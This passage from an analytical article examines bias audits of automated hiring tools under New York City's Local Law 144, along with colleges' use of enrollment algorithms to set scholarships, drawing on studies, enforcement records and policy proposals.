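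The employer may also have commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. The law also treats each missing notice as a separate violation, so the penalty could be higher. An employer with bad results therefore has a reason to risk the fine. This could help explain why nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, and published audits probably show better results than audits as a whole.

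### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues searched for audits for 18 months, starting when enforcement began. They analyzed the 116 audits they knew of by early November 2024, which appeared in 44 reports. Each audit covered one tool and one type of position. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from comparisons of men and women alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's, and the rest showed few clear trends.

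This doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate. An audit that covers every category in the rule reports 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. In Wright and colleagues' sample, about 4% of ratios were 0.8 or lower. If each of the 23 ratios independently had a 4% chance of being that low, about 61% of audits would contain at least one. Real ratios aren't independent, so this is a rough estimate, but it shows how both studies' figures can be right.

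Small groups make low ratios more likely. In one of DCWP's examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would raise it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still report its numbers.

Many audits had more basic problems. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date of the tool's first use in 86% of them, although employers have to publish it. In 54%, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate as the rule requires. About 16% of the reports used test data. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores at random, so the results don't measure how the tool treats real people.

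Reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses. Legitimate pooling of data across employers may explain the overlap, but a reader of JetBlue's audit often couldn't tell how much of the data came from JetBlue.

Some companies also claimed more than their audits could support, as HireVue had in 2021. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. That fits Engler's worry about auditors who depend on their clients, though companies may not publish audits that their tools fail.

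### How much missing data could change a result

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Auditors report the number of such applicants but leave them out of the ratios, and DCWP doesn't let auditors infer anyone's race or sex.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far these applicants could move a ratio. Suppose n members of a group applied, the tool selected s of them, and another x applicants did not give their sex. If all x belonged to the group, its true selection rate would lie within these bounds:

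s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

The lower bound applies if the tool rejected all x applicants, and the upper bound applies if it selected them all. Dividing each bound by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio.

For example, suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 women and half of the men, and 50 more applicants did not give their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be as low as 40/150 (about 0.27) if none of them were selected, or as high as 90/150 (0.6) if all were. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2. The audit is therefore consistent with either a severe disadvantage or a modest advantage for women.

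With this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. But the method assumes that every applicant with missing data belongs to the group in question and that the other groups' rates stay the same, which Gerchick and colleagues concede is unlikely. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28%. In the example, if half of the known applicants are women, 25 of the 50 unknown applicants would be women too, and the range would narrow to between 0.64 and 1.04.

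Both percentages measure how often an audit can't rule out an adverse impact, not how many tools have one. Auditors could narrow the range by publishing the selection rate for applicants with missing data, as the study recommends.

### Disparities that pooled data hides

Pooling can hide a disparity even when the data is complete. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for warehouse jobs, and the same numbers apply for finance jobs. The tool recommends 70 of the Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 30 for finance jobs, and 50 of the white applicants for each. It recommends half of each group overall, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate is 1, but for finance jobs that ratio is 0.6.

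*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of masking at pymetrics, the vendor that Northeastern had audited. The study analyzed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, and pymetrics could not veto it. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

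The team then examined each position separately if at least 30 of its applicants had reported their race. They counted an adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, with a correction for the number of tests. By that standard, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. The affected positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. (The summary by Stanford's AI institute, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), wrongly calls this 26% of Black applicants. The share who applied to at least one such position was 31%.)

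The Northeastern auditors had passed pymetrics, but they checked models before release, using test data that may not have resembled the real applicants. Such a mismatch could explain the different results, though the later study didn't test this.

The data runs from December 2018 to December 2022, before enforcement of Local Law 144 began, so the study did not test any audits under the law. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of job performance and stress that adverse impact doesn't by itself make a tool illegal. But they point out that DCWP's example of a bias audit appears to merge data from different positions and employers, which made the disparities at pymetrics disappear. They recommend measuring adverse impact for each position. Engler's proposal to publish bias statistics for the models in a sample would have come closer to doing this.

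The study also found a harm that neither the law nor Engler's criteria would measure. More people than chance would predict were rejected by every pymetrics model that assessed them. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. An audit that compares groups can miss this because the people rejected every time may come from every group.

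An employer that relies on a pooled audit takes a legal risk. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, said that the hiring firm is liable, not the vendor (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). That is true under Local Law 144, but *Mobley v. Workday* may yet make vendors liable under federal law as well.

### Enforcement and the 2026 proposals

Engler wanted agencies with the data and technical staff to audit hiring software themselves. DCWP had little of either. Its commissioner told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said it had not received many complaints and would continue its "education-first approach".

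The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline about AEDTs never reached DCWP. Applicants also may not know that software screened them, especially if the employer has decided that the law doesn't apply.

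DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems, DLA Piper reports. Those problems are unproven, but the gap is large for a review of public documents, which is much easier than testing a model. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

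DCWP has since become more aggressive. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the agency more money and staff. *Don't Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their AEDTs. The agency is now better equipped to enforce Local Law 144, but the same staff must also cover pricing and subscriptions. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025.

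In October 2026, the City Council held its first citywide hearing on AI with representatives of major technology companies, when Levine's strategy emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). One of the bills before the Council, Introduction 2602, would require third-party validation before a company could market, sell or deploy an AI system. The bill covers AI in general, not just hiring.

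The US Chamber of Commerce opposed that requirement in testimony by Tomkowitz (2026), *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*. The Chamber argued that the requirement could work as a system of prior approval and hold back useful, low-risk software. It asked the Council to limit the duties to clearly defined high-risk uses and to replace approval with risk assessments and documentation. The argument about low-risk software is weak for audits of hiring tools, which the European Union's AI Act already treats as high-risk by default.

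The Chamber also objected that several of the bills would make companies comply with standards that nobody has written yet. The record of Local Law 144 supports that objection, because DCWP did not specify requirements for test data and some auditors used random numbers.

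## How colleges use algorithms to set scholarships

Vendors of enrollment software publish few details about it, so Engler read their documentation, went through software training and interviewed current and former developers for his 2021 Brookings paper on enrollment. He wrote in Tech Policy Press that people at three vendors had independently told him they wanted to "build a better mousetrap".

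This is good evidence of how the software works and what vendors want from it, but weaker evidence of what happens to students. Engler conceded that the data needed to confirm his concerns was not public.

Colleges buy the software because most of them depend on tuition. Yield, the share of admitted applicants who enroll, fell nearly 15 percentage points at the average college between 2007 and 2017, to 33.7%, partly because students were applying to more colleges. A college that misjudges its yield can end up with too few dormitory beds or too little money. Enrollment management aims to avoid this while also shaping the income and make-up of the class.

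Engler wrote that at least 700 colleges buy enrollment algorithms. He seems to have added up the client counts of five vendors: about 300 for Ruffalo Noel Levitz, 150 each for EAB and Rapid Insight, 100 for Capture Higher Ed and 30 for Othot. These add up to 730, but a college that uses two vendors is counted twice, so the true number could be below 700. Some clients may use the software only to forecast enrollment.

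### Prediction, then optimization

The college or a vendor first trains a model to predict whether an admitted applicant will enroll. The training data include past applicants' grades, test scores, family finances, home addresses and scholarship offers, and often how many of the college's emails they opened. Vendors most often mention logistic regression for this. Staff can then change an applicant's hypothetical award and see how the predicted probability changes. Flynn and Hussain (2023), in *Optimizing Financial Aid Packaging Through Data Science*, a presentation by Ruffalo Noel Levitz, call this modeling price sensitivity.

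The second step is to choose a scholarship strategy, the amount to offer each admitted applicant. In 2021 most colleges still did this by hand. Staff might try $5,000 for the bottom third of applicants by grades and test scores, $10,000 for the middle third and $15,000 for the top third. They would look at the predicted class and the tuition it would pay, then adjust the amounts and try again.

An optimization algorithm can compare thousands of strategies. *JANOS* (2019), a paper on combining prediction with optimization, uses scholarships as an example. Let pᵢ(xᵢ) be the predicted probability that applicant i enrolls if offered xᵢ dollars. To get the largest expected class, the college chooses the awards that

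maximize Σ pᵢ(xᵢ), subject to Σ xᵢ ≤ B and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ $25,000

where B is the budget for offers, in this case $2,000 times the number of applicants. A college that cares about net tuition, its tuition income after scholarships, would instead maximize Σ pᵢ(xᵢ)(T − xᵢ), where T is the tuition price. At Othot, the default was to minimize aid while keeping enrollment steady.

### Two applicants at $30,000 tuition

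Suppose tuition is $30,000 and the college can offer each of two applicants $5,000 or $15,000. Applicant A enrolls with probability 0.20 at the smaller award and 0.22 at the larger one. For applicant B, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.30. The college's expected tuition revenue from A is 0.20 × $25,000 = $5,000 at the smaller award and 0.22 × $15,000 = $3,300 at the larger one. For B, the larger award raises expected revenue from $2,500 to $4,500.

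| A's award | B's award | Expected number enrolling | Expected net tuition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5,000 | $5,000 | 0.30 | $7,500 |
| $15,000 | $5,000 | 0.32 | $5,800 |
| $5,000 | $15,000 | 0.50 | $9,500 |
| $15,000 | $15,000 | 0.52 | $7,800 |

The college earns the most by giving student A $5,000 and student B $15,000, regardless of their financial need. A might be poor and need $20,000 to afford the college, so raising her scholarship to $15,000 would barely change her decision. B might be well off and comparing discounts from several colleges.

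Engler thought discrimination could arise this way. Suppose 60 of 100 Black applicants respond to money like A and 40 like B, while 40 of 100 white applicants respond like A and 60 like B. An optimizer with no data on race would give the larger award to 40% of the Black applicants and 60% of the white applicants, so the average offer would be $9,000 for Black applicants and $11,000 for white applicants. A check that compared only the predicted chances of enrolling could miss the cause, which is that extra money changes those chances more for some applicants than for others.

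Engler noted that rich applicants, too, may respond little to scholarships, in which case the optimizer would give them less. The direction of the bias depends on the college's applicants.

### The University of Washington study

Engler's best evidence that the method works comes from a project that Aulck's 2019 dissertation, *Leveraging large-scale educational data to examine the freshman experience*, describes in detail. The university asked for anonymity, but the dissertation's introduction identifies it as the University of Washington. The project covered merit scholarships for out-of-state applicants, who pay higher tuition than residents.

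Aulck trained the predictive model on 72,589 applicants from 2014 to 2017, then ranked the 9,479 people admitted in 2017 by academic record and divided them into 20 equal groups. Everyone in a group would get the same award, and no group could get less than a lower-ranked one. A genetic algorithm generated 1,000 random award strategies and kept the 10% with the highest predicted enrollment, after penalties for breaking the budget or making too many or too few awards. It mixed and altered those to produce new strategies, repeating the process for 20 generations. The university used the winning strategy for the class entering in 2018.

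Yield among admitted out-of-state applicants was 14.8% that year, compared with 10–12% in the previous four years. Aulck reported a 23.3% increase, calculated from 12%. Engler repeated that percentage but gave the starting yield as 12.1%, which would make the increase 22.3%. Both starting yields give a gain of a little under three percentage points. Aulck chose the baseline that gives the smallest increase; a comparison with 10% would have given 48%.

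The university had no control group and compared one year's class with earlier ones. Outside consultants had set the earlier awards with their own models, so Engler pointed out that the gain over no modeling at all might be larger. But something other than the scholarships could also have changed in 2018. Aulck reported that the admission rate and nearly all other conditions were about the same as before, but still wanted a controlled experiment before crediting the scholarships. The model had predicted a yield of only 13.9%, so it did not account for about a third of the rise.

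The predictive model was also only slightly more accurate than a model that predicted nobody would enroll. It was right about 93.1% of applicants in the test data, compared with 92.8%. The data included applicants the university had rejected, and the model had no input showing which ones they were. Some of its accuracy therefore probably came from identifying likely rejections, which doesn't help a college decide how much money would persuade an admitted student to enroll.

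In a later chapter, Aulck tested the effect of the 2018 awards by comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoffs between award levels. Most estimates were not statistically significant, and there was only weak evidence that scholarships raised enrollment among applicants with lower academic rankings. This doesn't prove that the awards had no effect, because the comparison covers only applicants near a cutoff. But the optimizer depends on how applicants respond to money, and the evidence about that response is the weakest in the project.

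### Do students get less aid?

Engler's main concern is that colleges will use better predictions to offer each student the smallest scholarship that will get them to enroll. He writes that algorithms "excel at identifying a student's exact willingness to pay", but elsewhere in the paper he says the models aren't particularly accurate for any individual. The second statement fits the evidence better. A college can still save money with a model that is right only on average, as the two-applicant example shows.

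The Washington strategy favored smaller awards. After seeing early results, the fund's managers halved the minimum award, creating a new tier worth 4–8% of tuition. Engler concluded that the strategy lowered scholarships per student. That's plausible, but Aulck's published figures cover only students who received an award, and the share of admitted applicants who received one varied between years. Without the new tier, a student who got one of these small awards might have received a bigger one or nothing.

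Engler also cited a study of Southern Illinois University Carbondale that used neural networks and a genetic algorithm. According to Aulck, it was much smaller, with 4,082 students and six variables. The optimizer again recommended smaller scholarships and the simulated yield rose substantially, but a change of leadership kept the university from trying the strategy. A simulation like this is weak evidence of a real gain because the optimizer searches for strategies that the predictive model scores highly, and so tends to pick ones the model overrates.

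The rest of the evidence comes from vendors' marketing case studies, which at least show what the vendors think colleges want to buy. Othot took credit for 173 additional freshmen at the New Jersey Institute of Technology without a matching rise in aid. EAB advertised a 33% increase in net tuition at Aster University while the discount rate fell from about 22% to 16%. That fall would raise net tuition by only about 8% if enrollment and tuition prices stayed the same (0.84/0.78 ≈ 1.08), so most of the increase must have come from more students or higher prices.

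Engler conceded in a footnote that aid does not necessarily fall. If a college spends $1 million on scholarships for 100 students, and better targeting brings in 125 for the same money, the average award drops from $10,000 to $8,000. But the extra 25 students might have turned down worse offers elsewhere, or might not otherwise have gone to college at all. A college could also decide to hold the average award constant. Engler still thought lower scholarships more likely, because the software gives colleges an advantage in what is effectively a negotiation. To test this, researchers would need to know what other colleges offered the same students, and no single college's data includes that.

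### Graduation and bias

Engler's second objection is that colleges optimize for enrollment when they should care whether students graduate. He cited a study in which an extra $1,000 of merit aid raised the odds of graduating by about 0.9%, with much larger effects for need-based aid. An extra $1,000 in unsubsidized loans reduced low-income students' likelihood of graduating by more than 5%.

The effect of merit aid is small. About 62% of full-time students at four-year colleges graduate within six years from the college where they started. Merit aid of $1,000 would raise that rate to about 62.2% if the 0.9% refers to statistical odds, or to 62.9% if it means percentage points. The loan result is more worrying, because a student whose scholarship shrinks may borrow the difference.

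None of this research follows students whose scholarships were set by an algorithm. Aulck finished the dissertation in 2019, long before students who entered in 2018 could graduate. Engler's argument therefore depends on three claims, of which the first is the least certain: that algorithms reduce scholarships, that smaller scholarships increase debt, and that more debt leads students to drop out.

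Vendors may already be able to predict how students will fare after they enroll. A senior executive told Engler that they often know when "that kid shouldn't come". Engler wanted colleges to use such predictions to give students enough support, and ideally to optimize for a mix of yield and student success. But if an award raises two applicants' chances of enrolling equally, an algorithm that maximizes expected graduates will give it to the one who is already more likely to graduate. Black students' graduation rate was more than 20 percentage points below white students', so including student success could take scholarships away from Black students unless the college also measured how much aid improves each student's chances of graduating.

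Engler described how the algorithms could be biased but gave no measured case. In one of his examples, an applicant with a vision impairment struggles with a badly designed college website, and the software may treat the lack of clicks as a lack of interest. He said that only an audit of a college's data and models could show whether a particular group loses out.

Aulck left race and gender out of the Washington model to avoid explicit discrimination, but acknowledged that bias could still enter through income, geography and academic records. The scholarship fund's managers handled demographic imbalances after the optimization, but the dissertation doesn't report what they found.

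### Replies from enrollment managers

Brad Weiner, a data scientist who once worked for one of the vendors Engler named, wrote the most direct reply, *Algorithms Are People Too*. He complained that the links between algorithms and problems such as student debt lacked empirical support. That criticism is fair, and Engler wrote that the harms were possible rather than proven.

Weiner's argument for the software is about colleges with no money to spare. He imagines an enrollment manager whose model forecasts 300 new students when the college needs 320 to avoid layoffs. The manager can cut everyone's tuition by 5%, which mostly benefits students who were coming anyway, or use predictions to decide who gets a discount. Weiner thinks that critics who accept forecasts for the whole class but object to using them on individuals would leave the manager to guess who should get one. The example shows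 why colleges won't give up the software voluntarily, but it doesn't address the objection that the students who need the discount may not be the ones who get it.

He also argued that people choose what to optimize, so a college could aim for more low-income or minority students. Some evidence supports this. *Artificial Intelligence and Cost Reduction in Public Higher Education* (2026), a research review, describes a 2022 study that optimized merit and need-based aid together. The 2022 study identified seven strategies that more than doubled a measure of access while raising total aid by at most 7%. These were predictions, though, and no college had to give up revenue to carry them out. The review found only two empirical studies of aid optimization, this one and the Washington study, so five years after Engler's paper there was still little published research to settle the argument.

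New America had already criticized the idea that the industry sells neutral tools in *The Story the Enrollment Management Industry Likes to Tell* (2021). The think tank later argued, in *New Book Aims to Bring the Enrollment Management Industry Out of the Shadows*, that many enrollment managers would like more diverse campuses but take orders from the people who pay them. Engler's evidence is consistent with this, since vendors emphasize yield and tuition in their case studies.

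Enrollment managers discussed Engler's claims at a University of Southern California panel in 2023. One question in the slides, CERPP's *Algorithms and Analytics in Service of Institutional Mission* (2023), is whether the concern is an overreaction. The slides describe the most selective colleges as the ones "in the hot seat" and less selective colleges, which need the revenue to operate, as not the focus. But Engler was writing about hundreds of colleges, and those that depend on tuition have the strongest reason to use algorithms in the ways that worry him.

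### What Engler asked of colleges

Engler wanted to bar colleges from considering an applicant's likelihood of enrolling when they decide whom to admit or award need-based aid. Weiner agreed with both limits. He added that colleges would have trouble hiding the use of yield predictions in admissions, because the strongest applicants have the most choices and are often the least likely to enroll. A college that followed the predictions would reject its best applicants and have to explain this to their high schools. The limit on need-based aid would have more effect, since several vendors told Engler that their process can allocate a mix of need-based and merit aid.

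Engler would let colleges use algorithms to set merit scholarships if they meet certain conditions. They should write down their goals before building a model and document the data and methods. They should check whether the chosen strategy is likely to reduce graduation or retention, and have people judge the quality of applications instead of relying on grades and test scores. He also suggested having people set a random sample of awards without the algorithm and comparing those awards with the algorithm's. That sample could provide part of the control group that the Washington study lacked.

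Engler also recommends that colleges audit their algorithms for bias, or require vendors to do so, and publish the main results. This is looser than his standard for hiring audits because a college could audit itself.

Engler recommended interpretable models such as logistic regression, and colleges would probably lose little accuracy by using them. At Washington, logistic regression ranked a random student who enrolled above a random student who didn't about 80% of the time, compared with 85% for the best models. In 2026, *Evaluating machine learning techniques for enrollment prediction in higher education* also found logistic regression competitive with more complex methods at a small private university.

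Engler wanted colleges to use the optimizer's constraints deliberately, for example by rejecting strategies that would underrepresent a racial group. In the invented example with 200 applicants, the college could equalize the average offers by giving the larger award to 20 more Black applicants who respond like A. Each switch costs $1,700, for a total of $34,000, or 3.6% of the $950,000 the college expects in net tuition. But the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, and a scholarship rule that explicitly uses race now carries a serious legal risk, so a constraint based on family income would be safer.

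Engler wanted each college to employ a data scientist who could challenge the algorithm's vendor, which was the recommendation Weiner liked best. Finally, he asked colleges not to reduce average scholarships, or at least to spend any savings on student support.

### Disclosure and education policy since 2021

Engler asked state legislators to make public colleges document how they use these algorithms and to press vendors for technical details. He suggested that legislators consider paying for an independent assessment if their state's colleges were meeting less of students' financial need. He wanted the Education Department to survey colleges and issue guidance, and Congress to make student financial data easier for researchers to use. Disclosure could also help applicants. The computer scientist Neil Heffernan said in Government Technology's *Enrollment Algorithms Raise Equity Concerns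 in Higher Ed* that many applicants don't know their data helps determine their aid offers.

The department has since demanded much more data, mainly about admissions and race. In summer 2025 it ordered a new survey, the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS). Colleges must report, by race and sex, the test scores, grades and family incomes of applicants, admitted applicants and enrolled students, according to Garcia (2026), in *Washington Wants More Race Data From Colleges*. Researchers could use these figures to find disparities, but not to learn what a college set its optimizer to maximize.

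The first round of ACTS reporting went badly. *Learning from the Initial ACTS Reporting* (Keller, 2026) drew on a survey of nearly 600 people who handle colleges' data. *Vast Majority of Institutions Found ACTS Data Collection Burdensome* (Alonso, 2026) reported that only 17% of the colleges had all seven years of undergraduate admissions data. Some had not kept data on applicants who didn't enroll. An auditor of a scholarship algorithm would need those records, because the model learns from the difference between people who accepted an offer and people who turned it down.

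Engler also wrote that the European Commission considered enrollment algorithms high-risk in its 2021 proposal for an AI law. The European Union's 2024 AI Act lists systems that determine access or admission to education as high-risk. It doesn't name scholarship pricing, so it doesn't clearly cover software that only sets awards for admitted students.

Marcus (2026), in *With free-tuition promises, some colleges try to untangle confusion*, reports that some American colleges now promise free tuition to families below a certain income, often to make the real cost clearer without necessarily expanding aid. Under such a promise, a low-income applicant's tuition no longer depends on a model's prediction of how they will respond to a discount. Families above the income limit may still get an individually calculated offer.
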